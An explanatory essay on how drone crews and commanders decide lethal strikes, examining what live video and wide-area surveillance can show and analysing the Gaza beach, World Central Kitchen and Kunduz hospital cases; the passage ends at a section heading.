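# Real-time video and human judgement in remote lethal targeting

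## How a strike is decided from a distance, and why video is expected to help

Remote lethal targeting is the use of deadly weapons by people who are far from the target and know it mainly through sensors. The best-known aircraft used for this is the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that carries cameras and missiles and can fly for twelve hours or more. The crew normally works from the United States and controls the aircraft by satellite, according to Air Combat Command's fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper*. Analysts, commanders and lawyers at other sites can watch the same live video. Together with the crew, they have to work out whether a figure on a screen is someone they may lawfully kill, who else is nearby, and whether to act or wait.

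The real-time context of a strike decision is everything the people deciding on the strike know at that moment, from the video and from every other source (informants, intercepted calls, troops on the ground). In *Above the law*, Krebs (2023) finds that the growing military reliance on aerial video rests on an assumption that video supplies immediate, accurate and timely information. This assumption is usually accompanied by the belief that people who see more make better decisions.

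### The people around the screen

Two people fly a Reaper. The pilot, an officer, commands the mission, controls the aircraft and releases the weapon once someone with the authority has approved it. The sensor operator points the cameras and often guides the missile with a laser. A mission intelligence coordinator passes information between the crew and the unit they are supporting. Screeners, the imagery analysts who watch the feed and report what it shows, often work at another base. Jones (2021), in *'People's Lives Are in Your Hands'*, a magazine report that draws on interviews with two drone operators, describes analysts directing the camera through requests to zoom in, zoom out or stay on a moped. Creech Air Force Base's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* says analysts can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun, and much of the case for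 video depends on whether they can.

Unmanned aircraft need many people to operate them. For a single 24-hour patrol, The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) counts ten pilots, ten sensor operators and ten mission coordinators at the control centres, plus a video crew of thirty, mechanics, signals analysts and managers. The ratio of staff to aircraft may be changing, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* reports that one operator can now control up to three aircraft in a newer set-up.

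In the war against Islamic State in Iraq, groups called strike cells watched video feeds, weighed the information and authorised or directed strikes. They worked far from the front line and got most of their targets from Iraqi troops there, not from American surveillance, as an airman told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Effective Support or Over Reliance on Airpower in Iraq?*. The cells included joint terminal attack controllers, who traditionally stand near the fighting, see the target with their own eyes and direct aircraft on to it. With few coalition soldiers on the ground, controllers began to clear strikes from streamed video instead, as Air Force Times' *JTACs using live video feeds to target ISIS* (2016) documents.

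A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the strike, and a military lawyer advises. Under the U.S. Air Force's *AOC Integration*, the lawyer in a fast-moving strike considers whether the target data are accurate and sufficient, whether the strike complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and whether the right person has approved it. A former Navy lawyer who supported a strike cell writes in Lawfare that real cases are not so different from a film scene in which the commander has to seek higher approval because a girl is outside the target building.

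The adviser's position has weakened since those accounts. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished the "civilian environment teams" that existed to limit harm to civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026). He has also called the services' legal offices bloated and duplicative (Defense One, 2026). According to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*, he dismantled the programme that placed civilian-harm advisers with regional commands. The Pentagon says it still considers civilian protection in every phase of planning.

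### From first report to assessment

The latest public edition of American targeting doctrine is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that the revision gives software a larger role and leaves commanders responsible.

The 2018 doctrine divides targeting by timing. In deliberate targeting, staff choose and check the target in advance. CENTCOM's *Fires Team brings coalition together for Operation Inherent Resolve* describes how, during the Iraq campaign, a targeting team briefed such targets to the commanding general and then alerted a strike cell in Baghdad or Erbil. In dynamic targeting, staff find or confirm the target during the operation, usually within the current 24 hours. Under the doctrine, the same general standards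 of intelligence apply to both, but staff may know a dynamic target in less detail.

An allied unit might radio that men behind a farmhouse are loading what look like rockets onto a truck. The doctrine divides what follows into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

To find the truck, the strike cell asks for a drone and the sensor operator searches the area. At this stage the truck is only a candidate and may belong to a farmer. To fix it, the crew and screeners work out what it is and exactly where it stands. This step yields positive identification, which is a judgement, made with a required degree of certainty, that the truck is a lawful target. American rules of engagement in Afghanistan and Iraq required "reasonable certainty". In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) complain that the word "positive" suggests a fixed threshold that the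 law does not contain.

The sensor operator then tracks the truck while others deliberate. If it disappears under trees for long enough, the identification probably has to start again. The fourth step, called "target", is the decision itself. Staff compare the truck with the commander's objectives, the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon, and the officer in charge approves or refuses the strike. If the expected harm passes a set level, the decision passes to a higher authority, which can be as senior as the Secretary of Defense or the President. Once the strike is approved, the crew carries it out, and everyone watching is supposed to keep looking for changes, such as a child coming out of the house. Afterwards the crew examines the wreck on camera and reports the result.

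Finding, fixing, tracking and assessing depend mostly on sensors, so a misreading of the picture in the first minutes can persist through every later check. A Reaper carries both the camera and the missile, and the doctrine anticipates cases in which one aircraft carries out nearly all the steps, with much less coordination and a much shorter approval process. For the most urgent targets, it recommends giving authority to the command post that has the best information and a direct line to the crew. In practice, this moves the decision towards whoever has the video feed. The same applies to planned strikes, because a deliberate target goes through the same steps on the day to confirm or cancel what staff decided earlier.

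Only some of the imagery is live. Full-motion video usually covers a small area at a time, and because it shows movement, staff can see behaviour such as a man digging, running or handing something over. Still reconnaissance images from aircraft or satellites help staff study a building or a road, but they become outdated. A photograph taken on Monday cannot show who is indoors on Thursday. Persistent surveillance means watching the same person or place without a break for hours, days or longer, using whatever sensors are available. Analysts use it to build a pattern of life, a description of what is normal for that person or place. One operator Jones interviewed considered eight hours a short time for this; surveillance of some targets lasts weeks or months.

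### What the law needs to know

Attackers use these pictures as evidence when they apply three rules of the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians, where "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances.

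Each duty depends on facts that video may or may not establish. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a person digging a hole beside a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb. An armed man walking towards an insurgent camp could belong to the group, or he could be carrying the weapon to defend himself in a lawless district.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. A similar presumption covers houses, schools and places of worship. States disagree about how much doubt it takes. Britain applies the rule only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed all the available information, and both Britain and France hold that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. NATO's 2016 doctrine included the presumption for objects but not for people. The International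 Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of these treaties, asks for as much certainty as is reasonably achievable, given the intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do.

The United States, which never joined the Protocol, moved furthest. Its 2015 Law of War Manual denied that any such presumption existed in customary law, on the ground that it might demand unrealistic certainty and reward defenders who mix with civilians. The 2023 revision reversed this. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, as the Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, announced in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) points out that the change is narrower than it sounds, because commanders may still attack with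 "some doubt" if they judge in good faith and take feasible precautions. They may not guess, and being a man of military age is not enough by itself to make someone a target. Critics thought even this change went too far. In Lawfire's *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), Charles Dunlap repeated his view that a presumption adds nothing to existing law and burdens American forces.

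Under all of these readings, a commander may act without certainty but not on speculation. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the time available, the danger to the commander's own side and the harm a mistake would cause. Using a drone changes these factors, and therefore how much doubt the commander may accept.

### Good judgement and good results

A good judgement about a target is correct and held with the right degree of confidence. Confidence is easiest to check over many cases. If screeners are 90 per cent sure each time they report a weapon, about nine in ten of those reports should be correct. If only six in ten are, the screeners are overconfident, and commanders who rely on their stated certainty will approve strikes they would have rejected had they been given a more accurate estimate.

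The result of a single strike is weak evidence of how good the decision was. A careful crew may identify a fighter correctly, watch an empty road for an hour and fire, only for a motorcyclist to come round the bend while the missile is in the air. Another crew may recklessly fire at a truck on a hunch and happen to hit a rocket launcher. The law similarly judges commanders on the information available at the time, although their duty to verify means they cannot excuse ignorance by declining to look. Over hundreds of strikes, luck should matter less, and better judgement should show in the death toll.

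### The case for video

Air forces and some lawyers argue that live video helps in deciding strikes. Lt. Col. Christopher Karns, a spokesman for US air forces in the Middle East, told Air Force Times that live feeds let controllers ensure that strikes complied with the rules of engagement and kept friendly troops safe. An Australian officer in Defense.info's *An RAAF Officer Explains* stresses that the Reaper gives commanders real-time awareness of the situation. Lawyers who make the case treat video as a precaution, and the Pentagon's manual lists visual identification by surveillance aircraft among the feasible ways of verifying a target.

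Politicians have put it more loosely. Schulman (2018), in *Weird Birds*, notes how often "precision" and "discrimination" recur in the Obama administration's accounts of drone strikes. Schulman rightly distinguishes the weapon's precision from any special ability of the drone to see, since a missile can land exactly where the crew aimed it and still kill the wrong man.

The serious case for video is that drone crews have advantages over jet pilots and artillery crews. A fast-jet pilot may have only minutes over the target while under fire, and artillery crews often fire at places they cannot see. A Reaper crew can wait for a child to go indoors, follow a truck to an empty stretch of road, or call off the strike. Nobody on the ground can hurt them, so they have no reason to fire early out of fear for their own lives. Haste and danger to themselves, two of the usual legal grounds for tolerating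 doubt, do not apply unless the drone is protecting soldiers under fire. Many people watch the video, so one may correct another's mistake. The video can also be recorded, which lets investigators replay it and gives everyone involved a reason to take care. Krebs, a critic of how armed forces use aerial video, worries that its benefits hide its blind spots, but she does not claim that armed forces would decide better without it.

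Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The feed carries the facts that matter.
2. Viewers take those facts in without losing sight of other information.
3. They draw the right conclusion, with the right confidence.
4. That conclusion reaches the person who decides, in time.
5. As a result, armed forces wrongly kill fewer people.

The first premise concerns optics, the next two psychology, the fourth organisations and the last casualty records, so no single kind of evidence can settle the argument. The conclusion can also be false even when all the advantages are present. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, after watching for eight hours with as many as six Reaper drones, American forces mistook an aid worker's car for a bomb and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

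Small weaknesses also add up. Suppose that each of the first four premises holds in nine strikes out of ten, independently of the others. All four would then hold in about two strikes out of three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). This figure is only an illustration, because real failures are unlikely to be independent, since a blurred picture makes a wrong reading more likely, and because another source will sometimes catch the mistake.

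The fifth premise can be false even if the other four hold every time. Video that makes strikes look safer may make them more frequent. If it halves wrongful deaths per strike while the number of strikes triples, the total number of wrongful deaths rises by 50%.

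## What a drone camera can and cannot show

A commander deciding whether to strike the truck behind the farmhouse needs to know if the long objects are rockets, if the men are fighters and if anyone is indoors. The case for video rests on the premise that the feed shows such things. How much it shows depends on the camera's geometry, the kind of light it collects and how long the picture takes to arrive.

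### Width against detail

A camera's field of view is the patch of ground that fits in the picture. Its width depends on how far away the camera is and how wide an angle the lens takes in:

width seen = 2 × distance × tan(half the angle of view)

The distance is the straight line from camera to target, which is longer than the aircraft's height unless the target lies directly below. Dividing the width by the number of pixels across the picture gives the ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The table shows the results for a camera 8 km from its target. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular aircraft.

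| Angle of view | Width seen | Pixels across the picture | Ground per pixel | Pixels across a body 0.5 m wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 700 m | 1,280 | 55 cm | about 1 |
| 1 degree | 140 m | 1,280 | 11 cm | 4 to 5 |
| 1 degree | 140 m | 640 | 22 cm | about 2 |
| 0.36 degrees | 50 m | 1,280 | 4 cm | about 13 |

A crew using the camera's widest view can watch a neighbourhood but sees each person as a dot, and when it zooms in fully to study one person, it will miss a family coming round the corner. Crews zoom in and out to get some of both, but one camera cannot provide both views at the same time. Wide-area sensors film a whole city at once, but at a lower frame rate and usually in coarser detail. Krebs adds that viewers focus on what is inside the frame, and whatever is outside it becomes secondary.

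The viewing angle matters too. From straight overhead, the camera shows only a standing person's head and shoulders, and a ten-year-old looks much like a small adult. A slanting view shows height. If the drone flies 5 km up and films from 8 km away, an adult 1.75 m tall is between 12 and 13 pixels high in the 1-degree view at 1,280 pixels, and a child of 1.4 m is about 10. The difference is two or three pixels, or roughly one in the 640-pixel picture. In a slanting view, however, walls and trees hide more of the ground, and the camera looks through more haze.

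### Heat, colour and sound

A crew can use a colour camera by day, but at night it relies largely on infrared, which forms a picture from the heat that surfaces give off. A warm person stands out well against cool ground, sometimes better than in daylight. But infrared doesn't show colour, so, as Krebs points out, crews may not be able to recognise a hospital by its red cross or red crescent, as armed forces are supposed to. Lettering can also be hard to read, because a printed sign is usually close to the temperature of the roof it sits on and there may be little contrast between them.

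Infrared pictures are also blurrier for a lens of the same size. Light spreads out when it passes through an opening, and longer wavelengths spread more. With a perfect lens 15 cm across, the smallest gap a camera could resolve at 8 km is about 4 cm in visible light and about 26 cm at an infrared wavelength of 4 micrometres. At night, the 4 cm pixels in the bottom row of the table would mostly record blur. Adding more pixels would not help, so the crew would need a wider lens or a closer aircraft.

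Most feeds have no sound from the ground. Viewers may see people scatter without hearing the shot, or see a man wave his arms without hearing what he is shouting. Cloud and smoke can hide the whole scene, and roofs hide anyone under them.

### Compression and delay

A camera that records 1,280 by 720 pixels at 30 frames a second and 24 bits a pixel produces about 660 megabits of raw video a second. If the satellite link carries 5 megabits a second, software has to discard more than 99 per cent of the data. It sends a complete picture only now and then, sends changes in between, and smooths over fine detail that most viewers would not miss. This works very well for films, but it may remove the thin, faint object in someone's hand that a screener is looking for. People involved in the same strike can also receive feeds of different quality, as happened at Baghuz in Syria in 2019.

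Video also reaches the operator late. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a satellite in geostationary orbit and back down, and encoding, relaying and decoding take longer. If the total delay is two seconds, a person walking at 1.4 m a second is 2.8 m from where the screen shows them, which seldom matters much. The missile's flight time matters more, because the person can walk another 35 m during a 25-second flight. By impact, the picture on the screen at launch is 27 seconds old, and the person may be 38 m from where it showed them.

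With the camera zoomed in to a 50 m view, the edge of the picture is 25 m from the target. Someone outside the frame at launch could walk at an ordinary pace and be next to the target at impact. The 140 m view would have included the walker at launch, but not a motorcycle at 40 km an hour, which covers 300 m while the missile is in flight. A crew guiding the missile by laser may be able to steer it away, but it has to decide from a picture that is two seconds old, and its command also takes time to reach the aircraft.

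### How much detail is enough

Engineers have a rule of thumb for this, which they owe to John Johnson, a US Army researcher on night vision. In work he presented in 1958, Johnson had observers look at scale models of military vehicles and of a standing soldier through an image intensifier. He compared what they could make out with the finest pattern of dark and light bars they could distinguish under the same conditions. The resulting Johnson criteria state how many pairs of bars have to fit across the target's narrow side for an observer to succeed half the time:

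- detecting that something is there takes about one pair;
- recognising what class of thing it is, such as a man or a truck, takes about four;
- identifying which type of truck or tank it is takes about 6.4.

A digital camera needs at least two pixels for each line pair, so the thresholds come to roughly 2, 8 and 13 pixels. On this rule, the person who is four or five pixels wide in the 1-degree view is easy to detect but hard to recognise from a still frame. Video helps because people walk in a distinctive way, and viewers can often recognise a person by movement alone. But people in a street may be half hidden, and the video has passed through a satellite link, neither of which was true of Johnson's tests. His thresholds also represent success only half the time, which is a poor standard for a decision to kill.

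Weapons are much harder to recognise. The body of a rifle is perhaps 5 cm deep, which is less than half a pixel in the 1-degree view. Applied literally, the criteria would require a picture only 8 m wide, with finer detail than the 15 cm lens could resolve. The criteria fit long thin objects badly, and viewers do pick out rifles, largely from their length and how people carry them, but a shovel or a tripod can give the same impression. The claim in Creech Air Force Base's account that analysts can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun is plausible at close range in daylight, but at 8 km in infrared they would be guessing from posture.

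The word "identify" also has two meanings here. An engineer who says that a camera can identify a truck at 8 km means that an observer could tell which model it is. An officer who has positive identification has judged that the truck is a lawful target. More pixels make it easier to tell the model but may not help the officer judge, because whether a man is a fighter, a hired guard or a farmer with a rifle depends on whom he works for and what he is doing. Sometimes his behaviour is enough to decide, for example if he is firing a mortar at soldiers. If he is only standing with a gun beside a car, even a perfect picture does not show which of these he is.

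### The boys on the Gaza beach

On the afternoon of 16 July 2014, an Israeli surveillance drone filmed eight figures climbing on to a jetty in Gaza City. The day before, Israeli forces had destroyed a container there because intelligence suggested that Hamas naval commandos might keep weapons in it. When one of the figures went into the wreck, an air force commander ordered the operators of a second drone to fire. The missile killed a boy. The others ran for the beach, and about 30 seconds later a second missile killed three more boys. The four were cousins named Bakr, aged 10 and 11. Journalists who had watched from nearby hotels reported within minutes that the victims were small boys.

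The Intercept's *Secret Israeli Report Reveals Armed Drone Killed Four Boys* (2018) made public the strike team's testimony to military police. Everyone involved said that, on the live feed, "we couldn't tell they were children". Israel's chief military prosecutor had closed the case in 2015 after investigators concluded that nobody could have recognised the figures as children from the air.

The geometry makes this believable, because two or three pixels of height are little to judge by and the cameras may have been pointing steeply down. Eyal Weizman, an architect who investigates drone strikes, told The Intercept that when he studied drone video from Iraq, he could make out weapons, and a child, only from their shadows. He could do so because the video was filmed early or late in the day, when shadows are long. There were no long shadows on the beach at half past three on a July afternoon.

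However, the Israeli military's drone cameras could show children in some conditions. Two days before the strike, the military had released a clip in which drone operators recognised children on their screens and called off attacks. The prosecutor did not explain what was different this time. Israel refused to give the families' lawyers the video from either drone, and without it, no outsider can tell whether the picture was too poor or the team misread it. According to Krebs, Israel officially attributed the mistake to misinterpretation of the drone imagery, which is not quite the same as saying that the imagery could not have shown the truth.

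If the prosecutor was right, though, and boys and men looked the same on the feed, it gave the team no reason to think that the figures were men. That belief came mainly from the assumption that only militants could enter the jetty. A naval intelligence colonel testified that nobody was guarding the entrance that day, so the area was not closed to civilians. Another officer said that the previous day's strike might have destroyed the fence. The video seemed to confirm the intelligence because figures appeared where the team expected militants, but boys playing there would have looked the same.

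People can also move while a missile is in flight, as happened with the second missile. After the first strike, the team asked a superior how far along the beach it could fire, then fired without getting an answer. One naval officer recalled that the figures were still inside the supposed military compound at launch. By the time the missile landed, they were outside it, on a beach that civilians used.

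### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli strikes killed seven people working for World Central Kitchen, an aid charity, as they drove away from a warehouse in central Gaza. Their vehicles had the charity's logo on the roofs. Australian Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin examined the case for his government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024) and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound.

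The feed did show some relevant facts. Earlier that evening, a guard on top of an aid truck had fired his gun into the air. Binskin found this clearly visible, and the drone operator saw it at the time. The brigade's fire support commander took it as a sign that Hamas was hijacking the convoy. At the warehouse, the operator watched two to four gunmen move among 15 to 20 people around the escort vehicles. As the group left, an operator wrongly reported that one of the charity's drivers had put a gun into a car. The gunmen drove north in another vehicle. The charity's three cars went west towards the coast road, where strikes hit them one after another between 23:09 and 23:13.

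According to the Israeli military's own inquiry, the drone operators could not see the roof stickers in the dark. Binskin accepted this and recommended markers that work by day and by night. The finding is consistent with how printed signs appear in infrared, and an analyst in the BBC's *Gaza aid convoy strike* thought the logos suited daylight and would stand out much less at night. In Bellingcat's *Strike That Killed World Central Kitchen Workers Bears Hallmarks of Israeli Precision* (2024), investigators working from photographs considered it likely that the markings were visible from above, depending on the camera. Frankel and Magdy (2026), in *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*, also describe the logos as visible from the air. Neither account contradicts the inquiry, because a logo that is plain in a daytime photograph may still be missing from a night-time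 feed.

The charity contradicts Binskin's account. In August 2026 the military announced that it would not open a criminal investigation. Its statement, the IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026), admits serious failures and the mistaken identification of several people as armed, but does not mention the roof markings. World Central Kitchen (2026) replied the same day that the military had "full visual clarity" on the charity's clearly marked vehicles. The public cannot settle the point because it cannot see the unedited video. Binskin's account is the best evidence available because he watched that video and had no stake in the Israeli chain of command, though he could not compel witnesses.

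Israeli investigators had shown foreign officials a clip of about five minutes, which viewers found grainy and hard to follow. The unedited video was better, and Binskin attributed the difference to editing and transmission. Critics who judge a strike from a released clip may therefore underestimate what the crew could see. They may also overestimate it, since Weizman warns that armed forces choose their clearest footage for publication.

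The mistaken gun and the unseen logos were different kinds of failure. Staff who studied the video the next morning acknowledged that the driver had not been holding a weapon, so the recording contained enough detail to correct the mistake. The operator needed more time or a more open mind. If the inquiry is right, the logos were not visible in the feed, and looking longer would not have revealed them.

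The identity of the people mattered more than either. The head of the Israeli inquiry told the Australian Government's adviser that the brigade had identified the gunmen as Hamas from the drone video alone. The men were guards supplied by the charity's local contractor. The video correctly showed that they were armed, but it could not show who they worked for or whether they belonged to Hamas. The facts that would have protected the aid workers, including their vehicles and planned route, were in an annex to an operations order that had not reached the brigade or the drone operator.

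### The hospital at Kunduz

The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 helps test whether distance was to blame in the two Gaza cases, where the people watching were far from the target. The hospital was run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The crew that attacked it was above the city in an AC-130U, a large gunship with television and infrared sensors for finding targets. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes and then fired 211 rounds into it over half an hour. The investigators counted at least 30 dead. MSF later put the figure at 42.

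The intended target was an Afghan intelligence building about 400 m from the hospital, which the Americans believed the Taliban held. The crew received the correct coordinates, but the aircraft had taken defensive measures against a threat from the ground, which made its sensors less precise. The system pointed the cameras at an empty field. According to the official summary quoted by Texas Public Radio (2016), the crew initially failed to find the building because of the aircraft's distance from the site. An error of a tenth of a degree in the camera's angle is 14 m on the ground at 8 km and 28 m at 16 km. The crew looked for a large compound near the field and found the hospital.

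Later the aircraft moved overhead, and its sensors became more accurate. An operator entered the coordinates again, saw the correct building, which looked to him like a prison, and asked for confirmation before anyone declared people hostile. The controller on the ground could see neither building. He passed on an Afghan description of a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate, which he said was on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side. The crew concluded that the hospital was the target and set aside the correct coordinates.

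During the long watch, the crew counted nine people. One crew member could not tell whether any of them was carrying anything, and many were under overhangs or walking between buildings. MSF staff had laid two flags on the roof the previous afternoon, but according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the hospital had no internationally recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night. The crew were flying over Kunduz, but this did not help because they saw the hospital through cameras, much as a Reaper crew would have. What the picture contained depended a good deal on how far the camera was from the target, but not on how far the crew sat from the camera.

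The camera's limits explain only part of what happened. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off 69 minutes early without its usual briefing material and lost an important communications system on the way. It had no ready access to the list and did not ask anyone to check the building against it. When the crew reported nine men, the controller replied over the radio that the Taliban held the compound and that the men were therefore hostile. That claim outweighed an hour of accurate video of people walking about and sleeping. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's investigators found that nothing the crew had observed indicated a hostile act or intent.

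### What better sensors would change

Two of these cases are more than ten years old, and defenders of video can fairly reply that sensors improve. Better engineering can reduce some of the limits. More pixels allow a wider view at the same level of detail, although keeping 4 cm pixels across 700 m requires an image about 18,000 pixels wide and a data link that can carry it. Faster links and better compression preserve more of the faint detail and shorten the delay. Lenses with a larger diameter make infrared images sharper.

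Software can also help with the problem of location. Coffman (2015), in *Capabilities Assessment and Employment Recommendations for Full Motion Video Optical Navigation Exploitation*, found that US Marines could not get map coordinates from live video in real time, even though location was what users of such video most often asked for. The software he assessed could do this by reconstructing the scene from the video. If such software had compared the building on the gunship's screen with the coordinates and the no-strike list, it might have prevented the Kunduz attack. Besides markers for night-time use, Binskin recommended that aid groups share their vehicles' satellite positions with the military, so that drone operators would not have to read roof markings.

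Even a better camera would not shorten a missile's flight or show who is about to ride round the corner, and an ordinary camera cannot see through a roof at any resolution. Sharper video also does not establish a person's status. A much better camera over Gaza in April 2024 might have shown the logos and an empty-handed driver, which could well have saved seven lives. It would also have shown the guard on the truck more clearly, with a real gun, but the brigade would still have had to find out from someone else whose guard he was.

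## What watching a whole area, or one person for days, adds

Video of where the guard on the aid truck had set out from, or of his work over the previous week, might have given a clue to whom he worked for. Breadth, or seeing a whole town at once, lets analysts connect one place with another. Duration, or watching one person or place for a long time, lets them learn what is usual. People often use the word "persistent" for both, but a camera can provide either without the other. An aircraft that films a city for an hour records thousands of journeys, but an hour is too short to show anyone's routine. A drone that stays over one courtyard for three weeks records a household's routine, but when a visitor drives off, the crew has to choose between following him and watching the courtyard.

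### From an explosion back to a house

Wide-area motion imagery uses a cluster of cameras under one aircraft to photograph a city-sized area, typically once or twice a second in the early systems, and a computer stores the pictures. The US military used the technique in Iraq to counter roadside bombs. As Aviation Today (2013) explains, the cameras recorded the activity around a buried bomb, although they could not show the bomb itself.

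Software first joins the pictures from the separate cameras into one image and aligns it with a map. Because the aircraft circles, tall buildings seem to lean one way and then the other, and simple software wrongly detects the leaning as movement. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *From Video to Knowledge* describes a program that corrects for this, so that only moving people and vehicles stand out from the background. The program then links each moving dot from one picture to the next to produce a track.

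Suppose a bomb explodes beside a road at 10:40. An analyst opens the archive at that spot and runs it backwards. At 04:10 a car stops, and two dots leave it, stay at the verge for six minutes and return. The analyst follows the car back in time to a house, then forward from the roadside to see where it went. Soldiers can search both addresses, or a drone with a close-up camera can watch them. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Walking Back the Cat*, analysts using the US Army's Constant Hawk system could also compare pictures of one spot on different dates to look for freshly disturbed earth. This can reveal a bomb before it goes off.

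The track gives investigators a lead but falls well short of identifying anyone. Nathan Crawford, whose company fitted Constant Hawk to its aircraft, told Aviation Today that such imagery "doesn't show evidence directly but helps point to where evidence is". At two pictures a second, a car doing 50 km an hour moves 7 m between pictures, more than its own length, so in heavy traffic an analyst can start following the wrong car. An analyst who chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time at each of ten such places will get the whole track right only about 60 per cent of the time. Even a perfect track ends at a building, and the driver may have been the owner, a lodger or a man who borrowed the car.

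The New Atlantis' *All Activities Monitored*, a review of Arthur Holland Michel's book *Eyes in the Sky*, credits wide-area surveillance with helping to turn the tide in Iraq. It probably helped against bomb-making networks, because few other sources could show what had happened earlier on a street that nobody had suspected. But the United States also sent more troops in 2007 and many Sunni tribes changed sides, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in attacks was due to the cameras.

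### Area against detail

Constant Hawk went to Iraq in 2006 on crewed aircraft. Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras that the US Air Force hung under the Reaper, followed in Afghanistan in 2011. Its second version uses ARGUS-IS, a sensor from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that combines 368 cameras of the kind found in mobile phones. The figures in the last column of the table are estimates based on the number of pixels and the area, except the one for the first Gorgon Stare, which is estimated from its maker's comparison with the second.

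| System | In use from | Pixels by day | Area covered | Pictures a second | Ground per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant Hawk | 2006 | 66 million | about 25 sq km | about 2 | about 60 cm |
| Gorgon Stare, first version | 2011 | not published | 16 sq km | about 2 | about 50 cm |
| Gorgon Stare with ARGUS-IS | 2014 | 1.8 billion | 40 to 100 sq km | up to 12 | 15 to 24 cm |

*A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas*, a paper from the ARGUS-IS project, sets out the trade-off. At 15 cm a pixel, one square kilometre takes more than 44 million pixels:

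(1,000 m ÷ 0.15 m)² ≈ 44.4 million

1.8 billion ÷ 44.4 million ≈ 40 sq km

If the same pixels cover 100 sq km, each one covers a patch of ground about 24 cm across. Defense Media Network gives intermediate figures of 64 sq km at 20 cm, but at only five frames a second.

At 15 cm per pixel, a body half a metre wide spans about three pixels, which by Johnson's criteria is enough for detection but not for recognition. To get the 4 cm pixels of a drone's tightest close-up, operators would have to shrink the area to less than 3 sq km. ARGUS-IS therefore maps movement very well, but a crew still needs a close-up camera to see what someone is carrying.

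The radio link further limits what viewers can see. ARGUS-IS can send down at least 65 live video windows of 640 by 480 pixels, along with small pictures of vehicle-sized objects moving anywhere in view. At 15 cm a pixel, each window covers 96 m by 72 m. Together, the 65 windows cover 0.45 sq km, or about 1 per cent of the 40 sq km.

### The Air Force's test of Gorgon Stare

Shortly before the first Gorgon Stare was due in Afghanistan, an Air Force general told the Washington Post that the system would look at a whole city and that "we can see everything". McLeary (2011), in *"DO NOT" Field Gorgon Stare, USAF Evaluation Says*, contrasted that claim with a leaked memo from the Air Force's own testers. They found the imagery unusable on seven flights from October 2010 because the cameras drifted off the point they were supposed to watch. After repairs, the team flew 20 more times, for 234 hours,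 and finished on 23 December. In their draft memo of 30 December, the testers judged the system neither effective nor suitable for operations and recommended against sending it.

By day the cameras could follow vehicles but lost people who got out and blended into the landscape, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed drone spy system fails testing, according to draft report* (2011). At night they could barely follow vehicles. A software error produced wrong map coordinates in several tests, and the system was available only 64 per cent of the time. FlightGlobal also reported that a black triangle moved through the picture where the separate images failed to join, and that live pictures reached the ground 12 to 18 seconds late. A car at 50 km an hour travels 170 to 250 m in that time.

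The difficulty of tracking people on foot matters most for strikes, because an attacker who has traced a car still needs to know which person to watch when people get out. Testers of Angel Fire, a similar system for the Marine Corps, reported in 2006 that they could follow fighters on foot at 50 cm a pixel. At that scale a person is a single moving dot, and the result may depend heavily on how cluttered the background is.

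The Air Force disputed the memo through its spokesman, Lt. Col. Richard Johnson (2011), who said it was a draft and that a revised version in January listed three problems, all with fixes in place. In FlightGlobal, David Deptula, a retired general who had run Air Force surveillance, blamed the test process and human error. Winslow Wheeler, the defence analyst who circulated the draft, wrote in CounterPunch (2011) that it listed 13 serious deficiencies and that he understood the final version was fundamentally the same. The Air Force deployed the system that spring.

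Later versions fixed some of this. Sierra Nevada Corporation (2014), the maker, reported that the second version covered four times the area at twice the resolution and had a separate, larger infrared sensor. The company's *Gorgon Stare Benefits & Features* lists 8.1 billion pixels by day and 180 million in infrared for the current system. It can record both at once, so an analyst is less likely to lose a car that drives into shadow. But it has 45 times as many daylight pixels as infrared ones, so over the same area each infrared pixel is nearly seven times as wide. A person who spans three pixels by day would span about half of one at night. The company also reports more than 100,000 combat flight hours, which is good evidence that commanders want the system but does not show how often analysts succeed in tracking a person on foot.

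### Who watches it all

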